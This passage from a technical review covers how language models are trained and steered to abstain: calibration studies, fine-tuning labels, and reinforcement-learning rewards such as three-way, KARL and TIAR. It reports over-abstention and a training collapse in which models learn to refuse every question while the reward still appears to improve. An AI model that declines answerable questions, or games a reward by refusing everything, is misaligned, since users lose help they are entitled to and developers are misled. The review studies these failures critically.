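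For GPT-4o, an increase of 0.1 in confidence made abstaining about 12 percentage points less likely. Once the analysis included confidence, the effect of difficulty was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). The researchers also tested whether abstaining depended on how well related Wikipedia text matched the question, or on the question's topic. Per standard deviation, the effect of confidence was about ten times larger than that of any alternative.

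GPT-4o was reported to be equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, although the published coefficients for confidence alone give 56%. The reported figure was 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma.

Difficulty mattered more for Gemma. Its fitted coefficients imply that it would abstain on 61% of the hardest questions and 41% of the easiest at a confidence of 0.4. For DeepSeek and Qwen, difficulty had no significant effect in this phase once confidence was included.

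Difficulty may still be useful for deciding when to abstain, despite these results. The analysis predicts whether a model abstains, not whether its answer is correct, so a model that ignored useful information about difficulty would produce the same result. For GPT-4o, the difficulty score is its own success rate, which is close to what an ideal decision would depend on, but the score alone predicted its abstentions much less well than confidence did. For the other three models, the score is GPT-4o's success rate rather than their own, and Gemma's success rates had a correlation of only 0.44 with GPT-4o's.

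### Changing confidence and changing the threshold

The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. The researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations while it processes a question. They took 50 questions that Gemma answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly favored an answer over abstaining and 25 on which it favored one only weakly. They subtracted the second set's average activations from the first set's to get a "high confidence" pattern, and reversed its signs to get a "low confidence" one.

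They then added these patterns while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions with the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence pattern, compared with about 28% with no pattern added. About 67% of the effect came from a shift in probability between answering and abstaining, and 26% from a change in how confidence led to a decision. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the 67% figure.

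The experiment shows that this pattern controls abstention, but the pattern may not represent confidence alone. It comes from comparing strong and weak preferences for answering over abstaining, so it may partly represent a general tendency to answer. The probability shift that explains most of the effect is also very close to the decision.

Steering also showed how poorly Gemma's abstentions matched its errors. When it answered only 33.5% of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93%. Abstaining on most of the questions therefore avoided few more errors than abstaining at random would have.

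In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but none followed the instruction exactly. A model with a measured confidence of 80% should answer at any threshold below 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 46%. The figure was 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek.

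How often a model abstained also depended on how the instructions were worded. Gemma rarely abstained with the instructions that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the 100% threshold.

In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even when the analysis already included the calibrated probability, difficulty and the other measures. But it was worse than the calibrated probability at identifying correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. The models' abstentions are thus linked to a weak indicator of correctness, which may help explain why GPT-4o and Gemma declined so many questions they could answer.

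All of this concerns factual recall by models that did not reason before answering. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether reasoning models decide the same way.

### Training on human expectations of difficulty

Zhou and colleagues originally proposed training models directly on people's expectations of difficulty. No published study appears to have done so. Moros-Daval applies thresholds to a model's answers and reports no training, and Kumaran and colleagues do not use human difficulty or train their models to abstain.

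Existing training methods rely on the model's own results or uncertainty. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts a question as known if the model answered it correctly before training, and evaluates the trained model by whether it still answers those questions and abstains on the others. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) measures uncertainty by how much the model's sampled answers disagree. Neither method needs information about what people find hard.

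Human expectations could still be useful in training even if a model's confidence were calibrated at every level of difficulty. They could affect how much harm an error does, though they would add no information about its probability. If people rarely check answers to questions they consider easy, a developer might deduct 9 points for a wrong answer to an easy question and 3 for a wrong answer to a hard one. The model would then need a confidence of 0.9 to answer the easy question and 0.75 to answer the hard one.

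The opposite choice is also reasonable because errors on hard questions can be more difficult to notice. The second penalty Zhou and colleagues proposed applies to errors that people are likely to accept as correct. Choosing between these policies requires data on which answers users check, which errors they miss, and how difficult they expect questions to be.

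## Fine-tuning on examples of when to say "I don't know"

Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain by making "I don't know" the target reply to questions the model usually gets wrong. Most versions of this method date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, but newer papers still use these versions as baselines.

### The labelling algorithm

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, use the following steps:

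1. Sample ten answers to each training question from the model.
2. Grade them against the known correct answer and calculate the success rate.
3. Mark the question as within the model's ability if the success rate reaches a chosen cutoff, and as beyond it otherwise.
4. Write the target reply. If the question is within the model's ability, the target is one of the model's own correct answers. If not, it is a fixed sentence such as "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question."
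5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and their new targets.

The cutoff determines what the model learns. Suppose a model answers three questions 10 times each and gets 0, 3 and 9 answers right. These are the targets for each question at three possible cutoffs.

| Correct answers out of 10 | Cutoff 0.1 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
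| 3 | Answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| 9 | Answer | Answer | "I don't know" |

Yang and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.1, so a question counted as known if the model answered it correctly at least once in ten attempts. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, mostly used 1.0, which made "I don't know" the target after a single mistake. The question with 3 correct answers and the one with 9 would therefore both count as known under the first cutoff but have "I don't know" as the target under the second.

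If the cutoff is treated as an answer threshold, 0.1 implies that the penalty for a wrong answer is only a ninth of the reward for a right one, and 1.0 implies an infinite penalty. Few uses of a chatbot call for either penalty. A developer who has set a penalty for wrong answers could instead use the matching answer threshold as the cutoff.

### Why the targets for unfamiliar questions matter

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why this training works. When a training question is about something the model never learned, the model can't predict the specific answer well, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what sort of reply such questions usually have. It then gives that sort of reply to other unfamiliar questions after training.

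Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 unfamiliar training questions. If the targets are 100 different names, the best it can do is produce a plausible name, which will usually be wrong. If 70 of the targets are "I don't know", it minimises its error by giving "I don't know" a probability of 70%.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B by changing only the targets of the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions. One experiment used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached an even spread over A to D if the correct letters for the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions had been spread evenly, and half B and half C if those letters had always been B or C.

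They then trained three models on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The first was trained only on correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more as questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions regardless of familiarity, and its abstentions did not track familiarity. To teach a model when to abstain, the refusals in its training data therefore have to be paired with questions it cannot answer.

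This could also explain why ordinary fine-tuning sometimes makes a model less accurate. Yang and colleagues trained a comparison model only on correct answers, about a quarter of which the model was very unlikely to have known. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered perfectly, the comparison model got 87.7% right, while the models trained to abstain got 96% to 97%.

### The main versions from 2023 and 2024

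*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asks the model each training question only once. The training target is always the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it got it wrong. If Kang and colleagues are right, this should teach the model to guess at unfamiliar questions and then mark the guess as unsure. A system can then withhold answers marked this way.

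Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and averaged the accuracy above each successive cutoff, a measure called average precision. R-Tuning scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons on MMLU and ParaRel, a set of factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. The gains ranged from under one point to 17 points, and the largest were all for the 13-billion-parameter model.

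They also tried replacing the answer with a phrase such as "It is impossible to know", which is closer to the algorithm above. On ParaRel, LLaMA-13B then answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right, so it answered 38% of all questions correctly and 6% incorrectly. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered every question and got 67% right and 33% wrong. Abstention training thus lost about one right answer for every wrong one it prevented. If a right answer gains one point, this is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than about one point.

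A third variant sorts the questions without using correct answers. It samples ten answers to each question, calculates their entropy and marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure. It had a higher average precision than the original R-Tuning in 8 of 12 comparisons. But it always marks half the questions as unsure, even if the model can answer 90% of them.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. Besides the basic algorithm, they tested two versions that retain more information about the success rate. One adds a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that" to the answers, according to how often the model was right. The other keeps all ten sampled answers as separate training examples and replaces each wrong answer with "I don't know", so a question with three correct answers out of ten contributes three answers and seven refusals.

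The table's first column is the share of abstentions among questions that neither the original nor the trained model answered correctly. Over-abstention is the share of questions that the original model answered correctly and the trained model declined. The original model never abstained and was 73.7% accurate.

| Method | Abstention when neither model was right | Over-abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
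| Prompt only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Basic algorithm | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence phrases | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| All ten samples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Yang and colleagues credit the gains to the extra information about confidence. For the version with all ten samples, part of the difference may come from a stricter cutoff. Training on three answers and seven refusals for a question teaches the model to give "I don't know" a probability of about 70%, so a model that picks its most probable reply will decline. The effective cutoff is therefore near 0.5, while the basic algorithm used 0.1. When Yang and colleagues raised the basic algorithm's cutoff, abstention and over-abstention both increased too.

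Cheng and colleagues used Llama 2 Chat 7B and the full TriviaQA training set of about 87,000 questions. Fine-tuning made the model too cautious, so they added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. A correct answer ranked above "I don't know" for questions within the model's ability, and "I don't know" ranked above a wrong answer for the rest.

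They also trained a second model to score replies. They used its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, or to choose the best of ten sampled replies.

| Method | Right answers | Abstentions on questions marked as beyond the model's ability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |
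| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then best of ten | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% |

The total in the last column makes cautious models look better than they are because, with a cutoff of 1.0, declining a question that the model gets right nine times in ten counts as a success. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 69% of TriviaQA questions correctly when Yang and colleagues tested it with a different prompt and grader. After fine-tuning, it answered only 29% of the questions correctly, so fine-tuning may have eliminated more than half of its right answers.

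The advantage of preference training also depended on the questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, fine-tuning alone had a higher total than DPO (69.9% vs. 66.5%). There, 75% of the questions were labeled as beyond the model's ability, compared with 55% on TriviaQA, so there was less to gain from encouraging the model to answer.

### Keeping the part the model can answer

All these methods treat a reply as a single unit, which is wasteful when a long answer is mostly right. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) breaks the model's own response into fragments, such as single facts or steps of a solution, and has a larger model, Llama 3 405B, check them against a reference.

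How the training target handles a wrong fragment depends on whether the fragments build on one another. If the fourth step of a mathematical solution is wrong, the target keeps the first three and ends with "Unsure from here". If three of ten statements in a biography are wrong, the target keeps the other seven. Nothing in the biography shows that statements are missing, so this is closer to omission than to abstention.

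The paper measures correctness, the share of fragments in a response that are right, and completeness, the number of right fragments divided by the number a full answer needs. Suppose a solution needs six steps and the model gets the first three right and the rest wrong. Both scores are 50%. If the model stops after the third step, correctness rises to 100% and completeness stays at 50%, because ideal trimming removes only wrong fragments.

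In practice, Llama 3 70B was trained with HALT on biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and programming, using cautious settings. Correctness was 87%, up from 51% with ordinary fine-tuning, but completeness was only 25%. The abstract gives this as 53% of the completeness of ordinary fine-tuning, which would then be about 47%, but the introduction gives HALT's completeness as 51%. If the 25% and 53% figures are right, the model left out nearly half of the correct material it could have given.

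HALT samples several responses to each training question, and developers can adjust how cautious the model becomes by choosing which response to build the target from. A better response produces a less cautious model. Across four models and four datasets, HALT usually scored better on a combined measure of correctness and completeness than the method of Cheng and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning or random trimming.

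It is less clear whether people would prefer trimmed answers. With GPT-5 as the judge, a moderately cautious version beat the original model in 66% of comparisons on biographies but only 42% to 45% on the other tasks, where stopping early can mean giving no final answer. A second version keeps the whole response and marks the doubtful part as "Uncertain". Its responses were about as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning, and its unmarked fragments were about as reliable as HALT's. This version is probably more useful for a programmer who can test or edit the doubtful lines.

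### What later comparisons found

Newer studies have rerun the early methods on better models, with mixed results. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on ParaRel. On new ParaRel questions, R-Tuning had the best combined score for answering and abstaining of the methods tested. But on TriviaQA, Llama's accuracy fell from 68.4% before training to 26.3%, mostly because it declined questions it could answer.

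The paper attributes the problem to labels that sort whole questions into known and unknown, but its results suggest that the type of training matters at least as much. Fine-tuning on labels based on semantic entropy left Llama with 24.0% accuracy on TriviaQA, while reinforcement learning on the same training data left it with 47.3%. Rewarding confidence in individual answers raised accuracy to 61.7%.

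*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on AbstentionBench after training on 656 questions. R-Tuning had the best abstention score on two datasets with Qwen3 8B but was the weakest method with Llama 3.1 8B. AbstentionBench consists mostly of faulty or unanswerable questions, so these scores are only indirect evidence of how models handle questions beyond their ability.

DPO also did badly with Llama, which abstained so often that its accuracy on one dataset was 69.6%, compared with over 87% for the other methods. Cheng and colleagues appear to have found the opposite, but they used different training pairs. Pan and colleagues describe only pairs in which "I don't know" is preferred to a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues also included pairs in which a correct answer is preferred to "I don't know", and without these, nothing in the preference data discourages abstaining.

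### Reducing over-abstention

After plain fine-tuning, Cheng and colleagues' model declined 19.2% of all questions even though it had answered them correctly in all ten attempts. One cause is the proportion of refusals in the training data. Cheng and colleagues found that models declined more often as it rose. Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of questions that their model had answered correctly and incorrectly, so that it would not decline too often or too rarely.

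Lowering the cutoff also reduces over-abstention, but it leads to more wrong answers. To avoid retraining for every cutoff, Cheng and colleagues combined the labels from all ten possible cutoffs and stated the cutoff in each prompt, so a user can make the same model more or less cautious. Larger models also over-abstained less, with a rate of 10.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Fine-tuning can also make the answers themselves worse. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the loss was small, about 2 points for the basic algorithm. To avoid this loss, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of added weights to output a confidence score, instead of retraining the whole model.

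### Noisy labels near the cutoff

A success rate estimated from ten answers is noisy enough to matter even at extreme cutoffs. With a cutoff of 1.0, a question the model answers correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of passing. With a cutoff of 0.1, a question it answers correctly 7% of the time has about an even chance of passing. Similar questions then get contradictory targets largely by chance.

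Sampling more answers to each question helps only if the cutoff for marking it as beyond the model's ability remains a reasonable fraction of those answers. When Pan and colleagues reran R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers for each question and marked it as beyond the model's ability only if every answer was wrong. Under that rule, a question that the model gets wrong 99% of the time still has a 92% chance of being marked as within its ability.

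The grader also introduces errors. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the model's reply contained the reference answer, a method that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and a little over 80% on Natural Questions. Terven and colleagues point out that a failed match may only mean that the list of accepted answers is incomplete. More samples would not correct a label that is wrong for this reason. In mathematical solutions averaging 5.5 steps, HALT's grader misplaced the first error by about 0.6 steps.

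One way to avoid a sharp cutoff is to keep all ten samples, as Yang and colleagues did, so that a question with 4 correct answers gets nearly the same training examples as one with 5. This also makes the training set ten times larger. A developer could instead leave out questions near the cutoff, but those questions show the model where the boundary lies.

### Labels that go stale

A label describes the model that produced the samples, so it can become outdated as soon as fine-tuning begins to change that model. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest how large the mismatch can be. LLaMA-13B answered 42% of the ParaRel test questions correctly before training and 67% after ordinary fine-tuning. R-Tuning takes its labels from the model before training, so it would have marked many questions of this kind as unsure even though the model could learn to answer them. On topics absent from the training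 data, accuracy rose only from 34% to 42%, so the labels would have remained more accurate there.

Cheng and colleagues tested a more extreme mismatch by training Llama 2 7B on labels from other models. Over-abstention rose from 19.2% to 27.7% with labels from Mistral 7B and to 36.4% with labels from Baichuan2 7B. Some of the increase probably occurred because both sets of labels contained more refusals, but the result still supports testing the same model that will be trained.

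The direct remedy is to sample and grade the model's replies again after each round of training, but this takes a lot of compute. The preference training of Cheng and colleagues is a partial remedy, since it uses fresh replies from the fine-tuned model but keeps the original labels. Reinforcement learning allows a fuller update because it already samples from the current model at every step. Pan and colleagues use eight of these replies to each question to re-estimate how often the model is right.

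### Learning what hard questions look like

A model can also fit the labels without learning anything about its own ability. If the target for most questions about minor politicians is "I don't know", the model may learn to decline all such questions, including those it could answer.

A model could take the shortcut of recognising general difficulty and still match many of the labels in the training data. Zhang and colleagues sorted ParaRel questions by whether LLaMA-13B answered them correctly, then gave them to GPT-3.5-turbo. Its answers varied much more on the questions that LLaMA-13B got wrong, with an average entropy of 0.744 compared with 0.436 on the others, so those questions were evidently hard for both models.

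Yang and colleagues argue that their models did not take such a shortcut. They asked 1,000 questions about who wrote scientific papers from 2023, whose answers the model could not have known. The version trained on all ten samples declined 86% of them but only 9% of the 1,000 easy questions. This result is encouraging, but a model that had only learned to decline questions that look obscure would also do well on both sets.

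The same model did worse on MMLU, where it declined only 9.5% of the multiple-choice questions that it could not answer, compared with 67.7% on TriviaQA, so its abstention depended heavily on the format. Adding 284 MMLU examples to the training data raised the MMLU figure to 79%. But the model then abstained too broadly. It also declined 45% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 34%.

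Training on a wider range of tasks may make shortcuts less useful. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on five datasets together and tested them on a sixth, R-Tuning ranked answers better than ordinary fine-tuning did. A stricter test would compare questions with the same topic, format and apparent obscurity that differ only in how often the model gets them right.

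## Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

Most methods that reward abstention in reinforcement learning use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training question, the model generates a group of G replies, and a grader gives each one a reward. GRPO then calculates, for every reply,

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

and adjusts the weights to make replies with positive advantages more probable and replies with negative advantages less probable. If all the replies in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Developers often add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. This penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point.

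### The three-way reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest scheme, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, the researchers also trained models with a two-way reward, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. Under the two-way reward, both earn −1, so neither becomes more probable. Under the three-way reward, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If the group instead contains a right answer and an abstention, the right answer has an advantage of +1 and the abstention has an advantage of −1.

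In larger groups, the average reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size G. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive when there are more wrong answers than right ones and negative when there are fewer. This matches the answer threshold of 0.5 for a one-point penalty.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives Llama's averages. The remaining replies are abstentions.

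| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward avoided about 7.5 wrong answers per right answer lost when the model had no documents, and 3.7 when it had them. R-Tuning did much worse without documents, avoiding 1.6 wrong answers per right answer lost, compared with the untrained model.

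The results were weakest on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. With documents, Qwen got 22.8% of these right after two-way training but only 8.4% after three-way training. Its wrong answers fell from 72.2% to 9.0%, a net improvement if each wrong answer loses one point. Both models still gave more wrong answers than right ones on MuSiQue, with or without documents, so declining every question would have earned them a higher training reward.

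### Setting the reward by estimated ability

A fixed reward for abstaining can fail badly if the model starts out weak. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B as a search agent that looks things up in Wikipedia over several steps before answering. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the agent should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%, but it abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right.

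GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have contributed to this. If a group of eight contains seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. A weak agent produces many groups with no right answer, and in those groups a small reward for abstaining has the same effect as a large one.

Their method, AWA-RL, sets a different reward for each question. The researchers first estimate the chance of success, p, with a version of the agent that they trained without abstention. They treat estimates below 0.05 as 0.05. The base reward for abstaining is then

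1 − p^γ,

where γ, the "courage factor", is between 0 and 1. If p is 0.2 and γ is 1, abstaining earns 0.8. At the best setting in their tests, γ = 0.2, it earns only about 0.28.

With γ = 1, this reward makes abstaining worth 1 − p, while answering is worth p. Answering is therefore better when p is above 0.5, as with a constant abstention reward of 0.5, but the difference between the two options is twice as large, which gives a clearer signal on very easy and very hard questions. With γ = 0.2, the threshold falls to about 0.25. The paper justifies the formula by comparing 1 − p^γ with p^γ, but the expected reward for answering is p, not p^γ. By the paper's comparison, the base reward alone should never lead an agent with γ = 0.2 to abstain.

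During training, AWA-RL also adjusts the reward for abstaining. The reward falls if the agent abstains more often in a batch than the estimates imply, reaching −1 if it abstains on everything, and rises towards 1 if it abstains too rarely.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions all require several steps. These are the average results for an agent they first fine-tuned on 5,000 searches by a larger model.

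| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Constant 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

AWA-RL produced almost the same share of wrong answers as the constant reward, but its share of right answers was four points higher. It also avoided collapse when training began without the 5,000 examples. In that case, the agent abstained on 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right, compared with 49.3% right when abstaining earned nothing. These comparisons change the base reward and the batch correction together, so they don't show which one prevents the collapse.

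### Looking for one right answer in the group

AWA-RL estimates ability before training for abstention begins. Another approach re-estimates it at every step from the group of replies that GRPO already needs.

In *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model generates 16 replies to each question. One part of the reward gives abstentions +1 if none of the replies is right and −1 if at least one is. It gives right answers +1 and wrong answers 0. A separate part also rewards right answers.

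This rule sets a very low bar for answering. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time, it has an 81% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts. If it gets a question right about 4% of the time, the chance is about 50%. The rule therefore discourages abstaining on many questions that the model nearly always gets wrong.

REIN also trains the model to write a short reflection between its reasoning and its final answer. The reflection earns a reward when its verdict on the draft answer is correct. On MATH, Qwen2.5 7B trained with the full method answered 50.9% of questions correctly and about 32.6% incorrectly, compared with 51.2% and 48.8% for a version that reflects but always answers. Abstention therefore prevented only about a third of the errors, as one would expect from such a low bar for answering, but with almost no loss of correct answers.

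Huang and colleagues also trained models with the three-way reward. On GSM8K school word problems, Qwen trained with REIN answered 93.8% of the questions and got 90.6% of those right. With the three-way reward, it answered 92.7% and got 86.9% of those right. Llama 3.1 8B hardly learned to abstain when trained with the three-way reward, and answered 99.3% of the questions.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found the opposite problem when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with the three-way reward. Abstentions increased rapidly and accuracy fell. Models often ended up abstaining on every question. All the replies in a group then earn the same reward, so learning stops.

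They traced this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common of the groups that affect abstention, and each one makes abstaining more likely before the model has had much chance to improve its answers.

KARL uses the same test as REIN, but wrong answers always earn −1. Abstaining earns +1 if no reply in the group is right and −1 otherwise. The first of two training stages applies a simpler reward to some of the questions, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a right answer have no effect on the model. The second stage applies the full rule to all the questions.

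The first stage matters because the rule can reinforce unnecessary abstention. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time when it tries, but abstains 90% of the time. A group of 16 replies then has a 44% chance of containing no right answer, and in those groups the rule rewards the model for abstaining even though it could often answer the question.

The next table compares the rewards for Llama on Natural Questions, which it was trained on, and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions not used in training.

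| Training | Natural Questions, right | Natural Questions, wrong | BioASQ, right | BioASQ, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| Reward only for right answers | 56.3% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.5% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL reduced errors and still raised accuracy on Natural Questions by four points over the untrained model. But rewarding only right answers raised accuracy by almost 18 points, so training with KARL loses most of that gain.

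Whether KARL beats the three-way reward depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. KARL scores higher on Natural Questions if the penalty is less than about 1.5 points, and on BioASQ if it is less than about 3.4. At a penalty of 4 points, the three-way reward would score higher on both.

### Using the share of right answers

KARL and REIN treat one right answer in a group the same as fifteen. TIAR, the method of Pan and colleagues, uses the success rate among the replies that attempt an answer:

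p̂ = right / (right + wrong).

If the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the average reward for attempting a question is 2p̂ − 1, where p̂ is the fraction of attempts that succeed. Pan and colleagues reason that abstaining avoids this result, so its reward should be the negative, 1 − 2p̂. This is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

Simply replacing the abstention reward with this value makes the model learn less from a rare right answer to a hard question. Suppose a group of eight has one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, so p̂ is 1/6. With the three-way reward, the right answer has an advantage of 2.12. If abstaining earns 1 − 2p̂, or 0.67, the group's average and standard deviation both rise, and the right answer's advantage falls to 1.54. In a test on AbstentionBench, this change lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points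 and raised the abstention score by only 0.15.

TIAR therefore calculates the ordinary three-way advantages first, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's advantage. In the example, an abstention's advantage rises from 0.71 to 1.37, while the right answer's stays at 2.12.

Under the three-way reward, GRPO's group average already gives abstentions a positive advantage when p̂ is below 0.5 and a negative one when it is above, so Pan and colleagues aren't quite right to describe the reward as treating all questions as equally difficult. TIAR's addition always has the same sign as this advantage, so it strengthens the existing incentive without moving the threshold.

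That may be why the gains are so small. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR had a better abstention score than the three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would do at least that well by chance more than a third of the time. It was more accurate on only 11 of 24 datasets. A weaker adjustment, with 30% of the full addition, made both abstention and accuracy worse, which is hard to explain if the full adjustment works for the stated reason. Each result comes from a single training run of 20 steps.

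### Using agreement between answers

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* bases the reward for each answer on how many of the model's other answers agree with it. The model answers a question ten times and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure", where "unsure" counts as abstaining. A second model groups the answers by meaning. An answer earns a point if it is labeled "sure" and at least five of the ten answers share its meaning, or if it is labeled "unsure" and fewer than five do.

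Correct answers earn a reward separate from the one for labels. Without it, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on almost everything, because a model can earn the full label reward by giving scattered wrong answers and labeling them all "unsure".

The separate reward does not solve the problem of consistent errors. If all ten answers are the same wrong one, none earns the accuracy reward, so rewards within the group differ only by label. Answers labeled "sure" earn a point and those labeled "unsure" do not, which trains the model to be more confident in its mistake.

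After training on ParaRel, Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA fell only slightly, from 51.7% to 51.3%. Llama 3 8B lost more, but much less than with fine-tuning. Both models had larger losses on the other two datasets. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 37.1% to 21.7% and Qwen's from 27.6% to 20.4%. On SciQ, which contains science questions, both lost more than ten points. The method still had the best combined score for answering and abstaining on all three datasets.

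### How training can collapse into refusing everything

The abstention trap has a possible mathematical explanation. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse a model that first chooses whether to answer. It answers with probability

a = 1 / (1 + e^−v),

where v is a number that training can raise or lower. If the model would be right with probability q and a wrong answer loses L points, answering is worth

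m = q − (1 − q)L.

The expected score is a × m. Its derivative, which determines how strongly the reward pushes v up or down, is

a(1 − a)m.

The KL penalty is supposed to stop the model from moving too far from its original value, v₀. Its derivative before weighting is

a(1 − a)(v − v₀).

With a weight of β on the penalty, the total push on v is therefore

a(1 − a)[m − β(v − v₀)].

The gradients of the reward and the KL penalty both contain the factor a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Both gradients therefore shrink as the model stops answering, so the KL penalty cannot quickly make it start answering again.

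The penalty is also too small to discourage total abstention. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, never answering gives a KL divergence of about 2.1. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as typical weights, so the penalty is at most about 0.11 points per question. If answering loses the model more than that per question on average, it gains by refusing everything.

This would do no harm if each question had its own v. Questions worth answering have a positive m, which would push their v up, and with a small β nearly all decisions would be right. The collapse requires three conditions:

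- Answering every question loses points on average, so the average chance of being right is below the answer threshold.
- All questions share one decision layer whose confidence signal is bounded, for example between 0 and 1.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Suppose the penalty is 4.5 points, which makes the threshold 0.82. The model has a 25% chance of being right on the hard questions, which make up 80% of the total, and a 95% chance on the easy ones. Answering is worth −3.13 points on a hard question and +0.73 on an easy one, for an average of −2.36. The losses on the hard questions push down a single constant in the shared layer that affects every question, so the model becomes less likely to answer the easy questions too.

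The model can in principle recover by giving more weight to its confidence signal, which separates the two groups. But the signal is bounded and its weight grows only logarithmically with training time, so recovery can take an extremely long time.

Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −2.36 towards 0, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. A developer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement and miss that coverage is falling to zero.

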